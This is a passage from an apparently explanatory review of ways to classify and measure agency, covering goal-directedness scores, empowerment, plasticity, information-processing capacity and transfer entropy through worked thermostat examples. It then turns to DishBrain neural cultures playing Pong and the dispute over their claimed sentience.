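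Kagan and colleagues also mention modern thermostats that use proportional-integral-derivative control. Li (2026), in *Handling Control System Uncertainty*, gives the standard formula:

output = P × error + I × accumulated error + D × rate of change of error

P, I and D are constants, and the error is the gap between the actual and desired temperatures. A thermostat that tracks accumulated error has a form of memory, so it belongs in Class II. But Kagan and colleagues put thermostats in Class I, even those that adjust their own thresholds. If those adjustments depend on the thermostat's past switching, it satisfies the Class III equations.

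Simple reflexes are another Class I example. Koch agrees that a withdrawal reflex can follow a fixed rule during a brief episode, but notes that spinal circuits change over longer periods and that training can alter some reflexes.

The hardest case is the recurrent neural network, which Kagan and colleagues list in Class III without specifying whether its weights are still changing. Once engineers freeze the weights, each new pattern of activity is a fixed function of the previous pattern and the current input, so the network belongs in Class II. During training, an external algorithm often changes the weights. Koch would say that only the network and the algorithm together are self-modifying.

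Networks with frozen weights can still learn in the everyday sense. *Dynamical learning of dynamics* (2019) trained the weights of recurrent networks and then fixed them. The networks could then learn to produce new patterns by imitating a teaching signal, and they kept producing them after the signal stopped. The new task was stored in the networks' activity. Either that activity counts as part of the rule, which puts a frozen network in Class III, or a system can learn new tasks without being in Class III. The same question applies to chatbots that learn a task from examples in a prompt.

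The table shows the effect of sorting these examples only by memory and adaptation. The last column is not Kagan and colleagues' own classification.

| System | Published class | Class by memory and adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with one switching point | I | I |
| Thermostat with a gap | I if listed as "on/off", II if "bang-bang" | II |
| Thermostat that uses accumulated error | I | II |
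| Simple reflex | I | I over seconds, possibly III over weeks |
| Recurrent network with frozen weights | III | II, unless its activity counts as part of the rule |

This version is easier to apply, and it puts frozen image classifiers in Class I.

### What a pass and a fail show

A system passes the test if it meets four conditions. Its response to the same signal changes after stimulation, unstimulated copies change much less, blocking the system's activity prevents this difference, and so does freezing the variables listed in advance. A system that passes has changed, through its own activity, what the experimenters chose to call its rule.

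That is weak evidence of agency, because the bioreceptor would pass too. Many industrial controllers would also pass, since adjusting a controller automatically while it runs is a standard engineering technique.

A fail doesn't rule out agency, even if every agent is in Class III, as Kagan and colleagues claim. A system that belongs in Class III can fail because the experimenters stimulated it for too short a time, recorded the wrong output or left out a reward that it needs. The result can also depend on when experimenters test the system. *Adaptive Control* distinguishes controllers that keep adapting from those whose adaptation dies away, and one of the latter could pass at first and fail later.

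Researchers can reduce these doubts by checking what the test can detect. In software or on a chip, they could deliberately change the gain by 5% and see whether the test detects it. If it does, a fail means any change under those conditions was probably smaller than 5%, though the system may still adapt under other conditions.

Even with perfect measurement, how strongly a fail counts against agency depends on how well supported the claim is that agents must adapt. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being an agent before the test, and that 95% of agents and 60% of non-agents pass. A pass then raises the chance to 15%, and a fail lowers it to about 1.4%. Someone who accepts the warehouse robot with frozen weights as an agent will expect fewer agents to pass. If only 70% do, a fail lowers the chance to just under 8%.

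## Other things to measure: pursuit of a goal, control over outcomes, and memory

The three-class test is of little use to anyone who doubts that agents must adapt. Other researchers measure how well a system pursues a goal, how much control it has over what happens next, or how much it remembers. The thermostat can serve as a test case for all these measures. Unless stated otherwise, the thermostat in this section has a single switching point at 20 °C, which puts it in Class I. Its sensor reads "cold" or "warm" equally often, and it can turn a heater on or off.

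### Agent or device?

Dennett held that people can predict a system either from its mechanism or from its supposed beliefs and desires, and that the second approach is justified when it predicts well. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. A "device" description lists what the system does in each situation. An "agent" description gives a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. The observer starts with even odds between the two kinds of description, works out how probable the recorded behaviour is under each, and updates the odds with Bayes' rule.

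A falling stone is easier to predict if we treat it as a device, because a desire to reach the ground does not explain why its path is a parabola. The neural network that picked moves for the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights. Dennett placed the thermostat on the borderline. Its device description, "heat when the room is below 20 °C", is about as simple as its agent description, "keep the room near 20 °C".

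In Orseau and colleagues' experiments, a triangle moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. As a device, it based each move on the kind of square ahead and its last move. There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, so about 280 trillion tables of behaviour are possible. As an agent, it headed for one of the balloons and made occasional mistakes.

The same formulas can be applied to the thermostat. Suppose it makes ten correct decisions, five when the room is cold and five when it is warm. The agent description has one unknown number, the error rate, and gives this record a probability of 1/11. The device description has two unknown numbers, the chance of heating in a cold room and the chance of heating in a warm one. It gives the record a probability of 1/6 × 1/6, or 1/36. The probability that the thermostat is an agent is therefore

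(1/11) / (1/11 + 1/36) = 77%

After 100 correct decisions, it rises to 96%.

The thermostat does well only because the device description has more unknowns to estimate. If the only device description were "heat when cold" with a single error rate, it would predict exactly as well as the goal description, and the odds between them would stay even. The result depends heavily on which descriptions the observer compares.

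In the ideal version of the test, the list contains every possible computer program, and shorter programs get more weight. This removes one arbitrary choice but creates a problem, because anyone can turn an agent description into a device description by adding a program that works out the best action for a goal. The added program has a fixed length, so the device description can never do worse than the agent description by more than a fixed amount, however long the record is. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for their programs' running time, which weakens this limit.

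The thermostat's 96% expresses the observer's confidence, not a degree of agency.

### Scoring the pursuit of a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett's idea, but their score is meant as a degree. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by supposing that it chooses at random. The calculation has four steps:

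1. Draw a causal model of what the system observes, what it can do and what follows.
2. Give each outcome a utility, a number that expresses how well it serves the goal.
3. For every level of success, from the worst possible to the best, find the most random way of choosing that achieves it.
4. Take whichever of these predicts the system's real choices best, and subtract the score of a purely random prediction.

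Using the most random way of choosing avoids assuming anything about the system except its goal and level of skill. For a single decision, the probability of each option is proportional to e^(β × expected utility). When β is 0, every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the best option becomes almost certain to be chosen.

Suppose a system has two options, each equally likely to be the right one, and picks the one that serves the goal 90% of the time. The best prediction gives that option a probability of 0.9. Its average score, in bits, is

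0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = −0.47

A random prediction scores log₂ ½ = −1, so the system's MEG is −0.47 − (−1) = 0.53 bits. A thermostat that always switches correctly is perfectly predictable from its goal, so its MEG is 0 − (−1) = 1 bit. This is the highest possible score for one decision between two options, although the thermostat is in the lowest of Kagan and colleagues' three classes.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying all the utilities by the same number does not change a system's MEG, because β shrinks in proportion. They also prove that a system's MEG is zero for any goal it cannot affect. If somebody unplugs the heater, the thermostat still switches at the right moments, but its MEG for room temperature is zero.

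A thermostat wired backwards, so that it heats warm rooms but not cold ones, also scores 1 bit. This is because MEG measures how unlikely a system's performance is to be an accident, and consistently bad performance is as unlikely to happen by accident as consistently good performance. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such systems a negative score instead.

Scores from tasks of different sizes are hard to compare because MEG adds up over decisions. A system that makes the right choice only 60% of the time scores about 0.03 bits per decision. Over 1,000 decisions it scores 29 bits, far more than a perfect thermostat scores for one decision. Researchers can report bits per decision, but the maximum score for a choice among four options is still twice that for a choice between two.

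An observer who doesn't know the goal can search a set of possible goals for the one that gives the highest score. The set must exclude empty goals. If it includes making the room as hot as possible, for example, a heater stuck on "on" scores a full bit.

The search can also be slow for large systems. Xu and Rivera (*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, 2024) argue that the most rigorous definitions of goal-directedness are hard to compute in realistic settings, and propose a simpler one. They generate some policies (rules for choosing actions) at random, and others by finding near-optimal behaviour for goals that reward only a few situations. Systems that look far ahead do better at such goals. A policy's score is how likely it is to come from the goal-based group, divided by how likely it is to come from the random one. In practice, a trained classifier estimates this ratio.

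The ratio is not very informative for simple systems. With two readings and two actions, there are only four fixed rules, and a random draw produces the thermostat's rule a quarter of the time, so the thermostat's score cannot exceed 4. Xu and Rivera tested their classifier on 10,000 artificial environments, in a case study with ten situations and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same place, which goal-based policies did less often. They had no independent measure of goal-directedness to check the scores against.

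### Missing cheese and misplaced candles

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Many of their objections use MacDermott and colleagues' own example, a mouse that may or may not be looking for cheese.

If there is no cheese, every route is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the unqualified definition is too permissive. One reply is that the mouse's MEG is zero, by MacDermott and colleagues' proof about goals a system cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard respond that zero is also the highest score available in that maze, which makes every behaviour equally goal-directed. This would be a serious problem for a score expressed as a percentage of the maximum, which would require dividing zero by zero. It matters less for a score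 in bits, where zero means the behaviour is no evidence of the goal.

The example does expose a real limitation of MEG, which cannot detect a pursuit that has no chance of success in the observer's model. A mouse that searches every corner of an empty maze still seems to want cheese, and a thermostat with an unplugged heater still seems to be doing its job. Researchers could test the mouse in a maze that contains cheese, or model a situation in which cheese might have been present. Rajcic and Søgaard also mention a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that first measures what a system can do, then how fully it uses those capabilities to pursue a goal.

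In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. MEG is zero if the goal is only to reach the black hole, but it can be positive if the observer also counts a shorter route as better. Two observers can therefore give the same mouse different scores if they specify different outcomes.

The most persuasive objection is that it is unclear how finely to specify a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A thermostat's goal could be to keep the room at 20 °C or to keep its own sensor at 20 °C. Both goals give a score of 1 bit as long as the sensor is accurate.

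An experiment can separate the sensor goal from the room goal. If somebody puts a candle beside the sensor, the sensor reads too high even when the room is cold, and the heater stays off. Staying off is always right for the sensor but is right for the room only half of the time. The thermostat still scores 1 bit for the sensor goal, but its score for the room goal falls to zero. Researchers would need a different experiment to separate "keep the sensor at 20 °C" from "keep the sensor at 20 °C until next March". They can rule out particular alternatives this way, but there will always be others they have not tested.

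Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that react to each other. MEG relies on a causal diagram without loops, but each mouse's decision depends on the other's. Methods from game theory can handle some of these cases, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The same problem arises with a heater and an air conditioner that have separate thermostats. If the air conditioner follows a fixed rule, an observer can treat it as part of the room, but this doesn't work if both machines keep adapting to each other.

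Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues could accept much of this, because Dennett's approach is about which descriptions predict well. Rajcic and Søgaard's objections are a bigger problem for anyone who infers from "this goal predicts the behaviour" that "the system has this goal and no other".

### What a system could control

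Empowerment does not require a goal. It is the largest amount of information that a system's actions can carry to its own later inputs:

empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all ways of choosing A

where A is the action, S is a later sensor reading and I is mutual information. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, motivate the idea with the question of whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even if they have no bottle to open, because the corkscrew gives them another option.

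Suppose that turning the heater on always produces a warm reading an hour later, and turning it off always produces a cold one. Choosing each action half of the time then sends 1 bit to the sensor. If a draughty window makes the reading come out wrong 25% of the time, in either direction, empowerment falls to

1 − H(0.25) = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits

where H(0.25) is the entropy of an event with a 25% chance. When actions have no effect, empowerment is zero. Without noise, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) also explains, it is log₂ N bits for N distinguishable results.

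The measure can cover several steps. In an open grid, a robot that can move north, south, east or west, or stay put, has 3,125 possible sequences of five actions. These sequences end on only 61 different squares, so the robot's empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.9 bits. Its empowerment would be zero if walls surrounded its square.

*Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) points out that an effect the system cannot sense adds nothing to its empowerment. For example, a heater that warms one room while its sensor is in another has no empowerment.

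Empowerment measures potential control, so its calculation ignores how the system actually chooses. The standard thermostat, the one wired backwards and one that switches at random all have the same empowerment if they have the same heater, sensor and room. A high score therefore shows that a body and its surroundings offer many options, but not that the system uses them well. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* accordingly treats empowerment as a property of the body and its surroundings together. It also expresses how much potential control a system gets per joule of energy.

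Measuring empowerment usually requires experiments. In ordinary use, the thermostat turns the heater on because the room is cold, so someone reading a log of its behaviour could conclude that heaters make rooms colder. Salge and colleagues require researchers to rule out common causes and reverse influence. The most direct way to do this is to override the thermostat and switch the heater on and off at random.

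The amount of computation also grows quickly, because 20 decisions with two options each give more than a million sequences. Most early work considered only plans that a system fixes in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) instead lets each action depend on what has happened so far, in a setting where a robot's behaviour affects how much power a person has. Its measure cannot exceed the number of steps times log₂ of the number of actions. For a heater that somebody can set to on or off once an hour, the limit is 24 bits a day.

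### Plasticity, the mirror image of empowerment

A system that affects its surroundings but never responds to them is also a poor candidate for an agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines plasticity as the amount of information that passes from a system's observations to its later actions. The paper calculates this with directed information, which sums over time steps how much the past of one sequence helps to predict the next item in another. Unlike mutual information, directed information can change when the two sequences are swapped.

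The thermostat's readings are the room's outputs, and the heater's actions are the room's inputs. The paper proves that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. In a poker game, each player's actions are the other's observations, so Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment. A player with more chips can choose from more bets, and so has more ways to influence the other player.

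Plasticity and empowerment also trade off, because their sum over the same stretch of time cannot exceed a limit set by the number of steps and the number of possible actions and observations. If random weather completely determines the thermostat's readings, the thermostat has 1 bit of plasticity per decision, because each reading determines what it does, but no empowerment, because the heater doesn't affect the readings. If the heater completely determines the readings, they contain nothing new for the thermostat to respond to. The paper illustrates this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the room at one end, the light is random and the lever does nothing, and in the room at the other end, the lever fully controls the light.

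"Plasticity" here means how much a system's observations affect its actions, not a lasting change in the system. The thermostat has plasticity even though its rule never changes, so a high score is not evidence of Class III processing. Abel and colleagues suggest a variant that measures how observations affect a system's choice of policy, which would be closer to adaptation. The observer would first have to decide which policies the system is choosing among.

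The paper speculates that a system is an agent if and only if both its plasticity and its empowerment are above zero. A thermostat qualifies, because changes in the weather affect its switching and its heater affects the room. The same thermostat would not qualify in a sealed room whose temperature depended only on the heater. The paper proves that plasticity is always zero in a deterministic environment, because the observations could not have been otherwise. Nothing could then be an agent in a video game without randomness, which is a strange result. Measuring the effect on a system with limited memory could avoid this result, since such a system cannot predict everything even in a deterministic world.

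### Two proposals that depend on unpredictable actions

*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for agency. S is the system's state, A is its action, S′ is the next state, and H(A | S) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the state is known.

- Choice means that H(A | S) is above zero, so the state does not completely determine the action.
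- Effect means that the action helps to predict the next state even for someone who already knows the current one.
- Predictive asymmetry means that predicting the next state from the current state and action is either harder or easier than working backwards from the next state.

The thermostat fails the choice condition because its reading determines what it does. It also fails the effect condition because someone who knows the reading learns nothing more from the action. A fault that reversed 10% of its decisions would raise H(A | S) to 0.47 bits and allow it to meet both conditions. It is odd that a fault could make a thermostat an agent. The conditions treat randomness as choice, whereas people usually think of choosing as selecting an action for a reason.

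The asymmetry condition adds less than it seems to. Hafez and colleagues define it as

ΔH = H(S′ | S, A) − H(S, A | S′)

which simplifies to H(S′) − H(S, A). If the statistics of the system stay the same over time, S′ has the same entropy as S, and ΔH equals −H(A | S). The asymmetry is then just the choice condition with a minus sign.

Hafez and colleagues simulated a double pendulum, which has no actions, and found an asymmetry of almost exactly zero. For a simulated running robot, the average was −0.56. They interpret the difference as a sign of agency. But any steady system without actions must have an asymmetry of about zero, and any steady system with some randomness in its actions must have a negative one, whether or not it has a goal.

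They also calculate bi-predictability, which is the information that the state and action share with the next state, divided by the total entropy of all three. It was about 0.48 for the pendulum and 0.33 for the robot. Here too, part of the gap comes from the formula, because adding actions enlarges the total. If state, action and next state each had 2 bits of entropy, even perfect prediction would give only 2/6, or 0.33. The ratio may be more useful for detecting faults than for measuring agency. In 168 trials where something disturbed the robot, monitoring based on these quantities detected 89% of disturbances, compared with 44% for monitoring the robot's reward.

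Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, compares two predictions of what a system will observe next. One predictor knows the system's action and the other does not:

agency gain = error without the action − error with the action

Suppose a coin toss decides whether a heater is on or off, and the heater raises a room's temperature by 1 °C if it is on and has no effect if it is off. A predictor who doesn't know the result does best by guessing a rise of 0.5 °C. The squared error is then always 0.25, while a predictor who knows the result has no error, so the agency gain is 0.25. Measuring in Fahrenheit would more than triple the gain, but Ye also expresses it as a fraction of the error made without knowing the action, and that fraction is 100% on either scale.

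If the thermostat controls the heater, a predictor that has learned the thermostat's rule can work out the action from the temperature reading. Telling it the action then doesn't improve its predictions, so the agency gain is zero. The measure therefore depends on how much the predictor knows before it is told the action, and it gives the coin a higher score than the thermostat.

Ye adds a disconnection test, in which the informed predictor receives a zero in place of the real action while the real action still affects the world. If the predictor's error rises, it was relying on the action. Ye also compared a small recurrent network that generated its own actions with a control whose actions were random noise with matching statistics. Both networks were trained to encode whether they were currently acting, and both did so with over 90% accuracy. After 5,000 more steps without that training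 signal, accuracy was 94.9% in the network that generated its own actions and 53.9% in the control. This is evidence about when a network keeps track of its own actions, a more specific property than having some effect on its inputs.

### Counting what a system can compute from the past

Information-processing capacity, or IPC, is the number of independent functions of past input that an observer can read out linearly from a system's state. Benavoli, Binder and Chen (2026), in *Efficiently and Reliably Measuring Information Processing Capacity in Dynamical Systems via Kernels*, explain the standard method. The experimenter feeds in random numbers and records the system's internal variables. For each target function, such as "the input two steps ago", the experimenter finds the weighted sum of those variables that comes closest to it. The capacity for that target is

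C = 1 − (squared error of the best fit) / (total squared size of the target)

so it runs from 0, for no reconstruction, to 1, for a perfect one. Adding up the capacities for a complete set of independent targets gives the total.

A three-step delay line, for example, stores only the last three inputs. It has a capacity of 1 for each of them, for a total capacity of 3, and a capacity of 0 for any older input. Its capacity for the product of the last two inputs is also 0, because no weighted sum of separate inputs equals their product.

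With enough data, the total cannot exceed the number of variables in the state. It reaches that number if the variables are independent and the effects of old inputs fade. If an engineer replaced the third stored input with the product of the other two, the total would still be 3. The list of individual capacities is therefore more informative than the total.

When the method is applied to the thermostat, the input is the temperature's difference from 20 °C, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the only variable is the on/off output. The best straight-line reconstruction of the current input has a capacity of 0.75. The other 0.25 comes from curved functions of the same input, because the output switches abruptly as the temperature changes smoothly. The capacity for every earlier input is zero because the thermostat has no memory.

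IPC describes what a system makes available to whatever reads it, and does not measure goals or control. The delay line scores three times as high as the thermostat, though it only passes numbers along. The capacity could still help an agent that needs to remember or combine past events.

The main practical difficulty is the number of targets. Covering delays of up to 20 steps requires 20,030,010 functions for degree ten alone. Benavoli and colleagues add that chance correlations in a finite recording make useless functions appear to have some capacity. If only 1 in 10,000 of the degree-ten functions passed a cutoff by chance, that would still be about 2,000 functions. Researchers usually raise the cutoff further but do not correct for the number of tests. Benavoli and colleagues' method estimates total capacity without listing every function and compares two systems with a single statistical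 test.

### Storage and transfer

IPC requires random inputs, but researchers can calculate some other measures of memory from an ordinary recording. *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* (2008) defines active information storage as the mutual information between a variable's past and its next value. *On active information storage in input-driven systems* (2013) contrasts this measure with excess entropy, which also counts information that becomes useful only later. Active information storage is zero for a series of fair coin tosses and 1 bit for a signal that alternates between 0 and 1, because each value of that signal determines the next.

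A predictable input can make a system appear to store information. Room temperature changes slowly, so a thermostat's last output predicts its next one well, even though the thermostat has no memory. *Guided Self-Organization of Input-Driven Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) describes a correction that counts only the information the system's past adds once the current input is known. This reduces the thermostat's measured storage to zero.

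The correction leaves real memory intact, as the thermostat that turns on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C shows. If half of its readings fall at random between those points and the rest are split evenly above and below, its previous output is useful only for the readings in between. It provides a full bit for each of those, so the corrected storage is 0.5 bits. In this example, the measure separates a Class I thermostat from a Class II one.

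Transfer entropy measures how much information one variable's past provides about a second variable's next value, beyond what the second variable's own past provides. If a sensor gives random readings and the heater follows them one step later, the transfer entropy from sensor to heater is 1 bit.

Transfer entropy does not measure causation. If the weather stays constant, the heater might settle into a regular cycle of ten minutes on and twenty minutes off. Its own past then predicts every switch, so the transfer entropy from the sensor to the heater is zero, even though the sensor still causes every switch. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a cracked record that keeps repeating the same passage. The sound still causes activity in the listener's ear, but it soon carries no new information.

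Using long histories also requires a lot of data. Estimating transfer entropy from ten past values of each of two on/off variables, plus the value to be predicted, involves about 2 million possible combinations of values. At ten readings a second, observing each combination even once would take more than two days. Simple counting methods give biased results when many combinations are rare or missing. Newer estimators reduce the bias but do not eliminate it.

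### When the system changes during the measurement

Most of these calculations combine observations from different times, so they assume that the system is stationary, meaning that its statistics stay the same. Suppose a thermostat turns the heater on only when the room is cold for one week and then, after somebody rewires it, only when the room is warm for the next. The mutual information between reading and action is 1 bit in each week. Over both weeks combined it is 0 bits, because the heater was on equally often for both readings.

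Learning distorts goal scores in a similar way. A system that chooses at random for the first half of a test and perfectly for the second half has a MEG of 0 bits and then 1 bit, for an average of 0.5. If the observer calculates a single score from both halves together, the system is right 75% of the time and scores only 0.19 bits.

IPC can also underestimate how much information about the input remains in the output. If an amplifier's gain drops from 2 to 1 halfway through a recording, its output is still an exact scaled copy of the input in each half. But no single multiplier recovers the input in both halves, so the measured capacity is 0.9 instead of 1.

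*A Unifying Framework for Information Processing in Stochastically Driven Dynamical Systems* (Kubota, Takahashi and Nakajima, 2019) extends IPC to systems whose response to input changes over time, by including targets that depend on the time as well as on past input. One of its demonstrations uses a simulated system that cycles on its own, so the effect of an input depends on when it arrives. The method works well when the change follows a regular rhythm. If the change depends on the system's own activity, each run may need different functions of time.

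Shorter recordings contain less change but also fewer observations, which increases the bias. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* recommends averaging across many repeats of an experiment, at the same moment in each, instead of over time. This is easy with software, but using 1,000 different neural cultures as the repeats would mix up changes over time with differences between cultures.

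Treating the changing rule as part of a larger fixed rule can make a system stationary in principle. The recording would then have to be long enough for the slowest variable to go through its full range many times, which is impossible if that variable is a gain that only ever falls.

### What each measure needs

The table assumes that researchers have already fixed the system's boundary and decided what counts as an input and an action.

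| Measure | Known goal? | Access to internals? | Intervention? | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-or-device test | A list of candidate goals | No | No, if the observer has a model of the environment | One record of behaviour, with longer ones more decisive |
| MEG | Yes, or a restricted set of goals | No | Often, to establish the causal model | Enough choices in each situation to estimate their probabilities |
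| Xu and Rivera's ratio | No | The full policy or internal activity | No | Thousands of example policies to train a classifier |
| Empowerment | No | No | Usually, by setting the actions | Repeated trials of each action sequence, which multiply quickly |
| Plasticity | No | No, unless measuring effects on policy or memory | Yes, to compare different environments | Long records of observations and actions |
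| Choice, effect and asymmetry | No | The state that the system uses to act | No | Enough to estimate the joint probabilities of state, action and next state |
| Agency gain | No | No | Yes, for the disconnection test | Enough to train two predictors |
| IPC | No | Yes, recordings of the state variables | Yes, by supplying random input | Long recordings, especially for long delays and complex functions |
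| Active information storage | No | Only the variable of interest | No, but the input must be on record | Grows rapidly with the length of history |
| Transfer entropy | No | Only the two variables of interest | No | Grows even faster, because it uses two histories |

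## Measuring living neural cultures

Neural cultures keep changing even without stimulation, so researchers who want to show that a culture has learned must also show that it would have changed less if left alone.

### From cells to a closed loop

Researchers start by spreading cells over a chip covered in electrodes and waiting for them to connect. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, the system behind Cortical Labs' Pong experiments. The team put about 800,000 cells from mouse embryos, or about a million human cells grown from stem cells, on each chip. The mouse cultures were firing in synchronised bursts within two weeks, while one type of human culture took 73 days. In *An extremely rich repertoire of bursting patterns*, Wagenaar, Pine and Potter (2006) followed 58 cultures for five weeks and found that cell density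 strongly affected how their activity developed.

Researchers then scan the culture to check that its cells are firing and that the active ones are evenly spread. In DishBrain, very lopsided cultures played no better than the controls. The scan does not show how many cells are alive or how strongly they connect. The chemistry of the liquid around the cells is also mostly unknown. Kagan and colleagues found that cells did not tolerate tests longer than an hour and a half, probably because heat evaporated the liquid and changed its concentration.

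A recording of the culture at rest provides a baseline. The DishBrain chip has about 26,000 electrodes but can record from only 1,024 at once, or about one for every thousand cells put on it. The electrodes detect spikes, so researchers have to infer the strength of the synapses. Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues, who studied organoids that balance a virtual pole, point out in *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids* that electrodes detect only the cells on the side of an organoid touching the chip.

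Researchers must next decide where to stimulate. DishBrain used the same layout for every culture. Robbins and colleagues instead sent 50 pulses to each neuron they had located and noted which others fired within 18 milliseconds, a sign of a direct connection. This test shows that one site influences another, but not which synapses carried the signal.

Closing the loop requires stimulating and recording at almost the same time, so stimulation pulses can show up in the recording as false spikes. In an early DishBrain pilot, this may have made dishes without any cells appear to play well. The team's first filter was unreliable, so they instead ignored all motor activity whenever the software sent a pulse, which also excludes any real spikes in those moments. Some experiments leave the loop open. For example, *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* used organoids to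 help classify Braille, and states that it did not directly test learning.

Controls and tests of retention come last, and they also have limits. The cultures being compared can differ in ways that nobody recorded. If an improvement disappears overnight, the electrodes cannot show whether the synapses returned to their old strengths or some other change in the cells masked what they had learned.

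### Neurons playing Pong

In DishBrain's version of Pong, a culture controls a paddle to hit a ball. The software signals the ball's position relative to the paddle by choosing among eight stimulating electrodes, and it raises the pulse rate from 4 to 40 Hz as the ball approaches. Every 10 milliseconds, it compares the activity in two sets of motor regions and moves the paddle up or down. Unlike the Doom demonstration, it has no trained decoder, but it does rescale the activity in the motor regions toward a common target, because otherwise a culture that fired more on one side would push the paddle to the edge.

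When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes delivered identical pulses at 100 Hz for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of pulses at random places and times. Then, after a pause, a new ball set off in a random direction. This design comes from the free energy principle, a theory that living systems act to make their input more predictable. If the theory is right, a culture should learn to avoid misses without any other reward.

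| Group | What moved the paddle | Sessions | Independent units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | Neurons stimulated according to the ball's position | 138 | 11 cultures |
| Mouse neurons | The same | 101 | 9 cultures |
| Rest | Neurons with no information about the ball | 42 | 20 cultures |
| Empty dish | Electrical noise in liquid without cells | 80 | 6 chips |
| Simulation | Random numbers | 38 | 3 random seeds |

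Kagan and colleagues mainly measured the average number of hits before a miss, comparing the first 5 minutes of each session with the last 15. Only the human and mouse neurons that received information about the ball while playing improved, and they finished with longer rallies than all the control groups. Dividing the reported t-statistics by the square root of the number of sessions gives a rough effect size for the improvement, about 0.9 standard deviations for the human cultures and 0.6 for the mouse cultures.

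The published p-value for the human cultures, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, overstates the evidence. It matches a test that treats all 138 sessions as independent, but a culture that improves in one session may well improve in the next. In the worst case, every session with the same culture would show the same improvement, and the effective sample size would be the number of cultures. The t-statistic would then fall from 10.4 to about 2.9 for the human cultures and from 6.2 to about 1.8 for the mouse cultures, and only the human result would still be significant. The correct t-statistic for each group is probably between these two values.

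The human cultures also did worse than the empty dishes and the random numbers in the first five minutes, so part of their improvement may have been recovery from whatever caused the poor start. The mouse cultures never missed the opening ball significantly less often than the empty dishes did.

A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. One group of 27 cultures received the usual pulses. For another 17, all stimulation stopped for a while after a miss. The remaining 15 got no feedback, and after a miss the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play continued. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved significantly during sessions, although late in the sessions the cultures whose stimulation stopped did better than those that got no feedback.

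Feedback therefore probably affected play. It is less clear that the cultures learned from the consequences of their own actions, because the three groups also received different amounts and patterns of stimulation. A yoked control would separate these explanations. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge the difference and suggest decoupling stimulation from the game in future work. They did not randomise the experiments, and the experimenters knew which condition they were running.

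Robbins and colleagues mention another reason for caution. Other researchers have reported that a hydrogel, a water-filled polymer without cells, learned in a Pong task. Presumably the gel kept traces of past currents, much as a memristor does. Kagan and colleagues tested kidney cells, which do not fire, and found no improvement. These cells are a better control for passive memory in living material than an empty dish.

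Any learning was short-lived. Performance did not reliably improve from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to start over each session.

### Activity during play

A culture can steer the paddle only if one set of motor regions is active without the other, and the recordings show that this happened more often during play than at rest. The correlation between the two sets fell over the first five minutes and then levelled off, while total firing stayed steady. This pattern is consistent with learning, but the fall was small compared with the ordinary fluctuations, since time explained only 1.3% of the variation in the correlation.

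A team that includes Kagan later reanalysed DishBrain recordings with a neural network that tracks changing connections. In *Graph-based representation learning of neuronal dynamics and behavior*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) report that high scores coincided with aligned activity in the sensory and motor regions. The alignment could have caused the better play, or the better play could have caused the alignment, since it changes the stimulation that a culture receives.

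Kagan and colleagues also used the free energy principle to predict that firing would be less random during play than at rest, and more random after a miss. They measured the entropy of the firing and found both effects. However, silence after a miss raised the entropy even more than random pulses did, yet produced less improvement. The entropy of a culture's firing is therefore not a simple indicator of how much it is learning.

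Some researchers look for criticality, a state in which each spike triggers about one more, so that activity neither dies out quickly nor explodes. If each spike triggers 0.9 others on average, one spike leads to an average total of 10, including itself. At 0.99, the total is 100. *Human neural organoid microphysiological systems show the building blocks* (2025) examines criticality in human organoids as one of the foundations of learning and memory. But a network whose connections never change could also be critical, so criticality alone does not put a culture in Class III.

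### The dispute over "sentience"

The claim in the DishBrain paper's title that the neurons "exhibit sentience" caused more argument than the data did. Thirty researchers signed a reply in the same journal, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). They challenged the key claim that a single layer of neurons can display intelligent and sentient behaviour, and defended the negative reaction among scientists. On the day the paper was released, the Science Media Centre (2022) had published a friendlier expert comment, but it described the results as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

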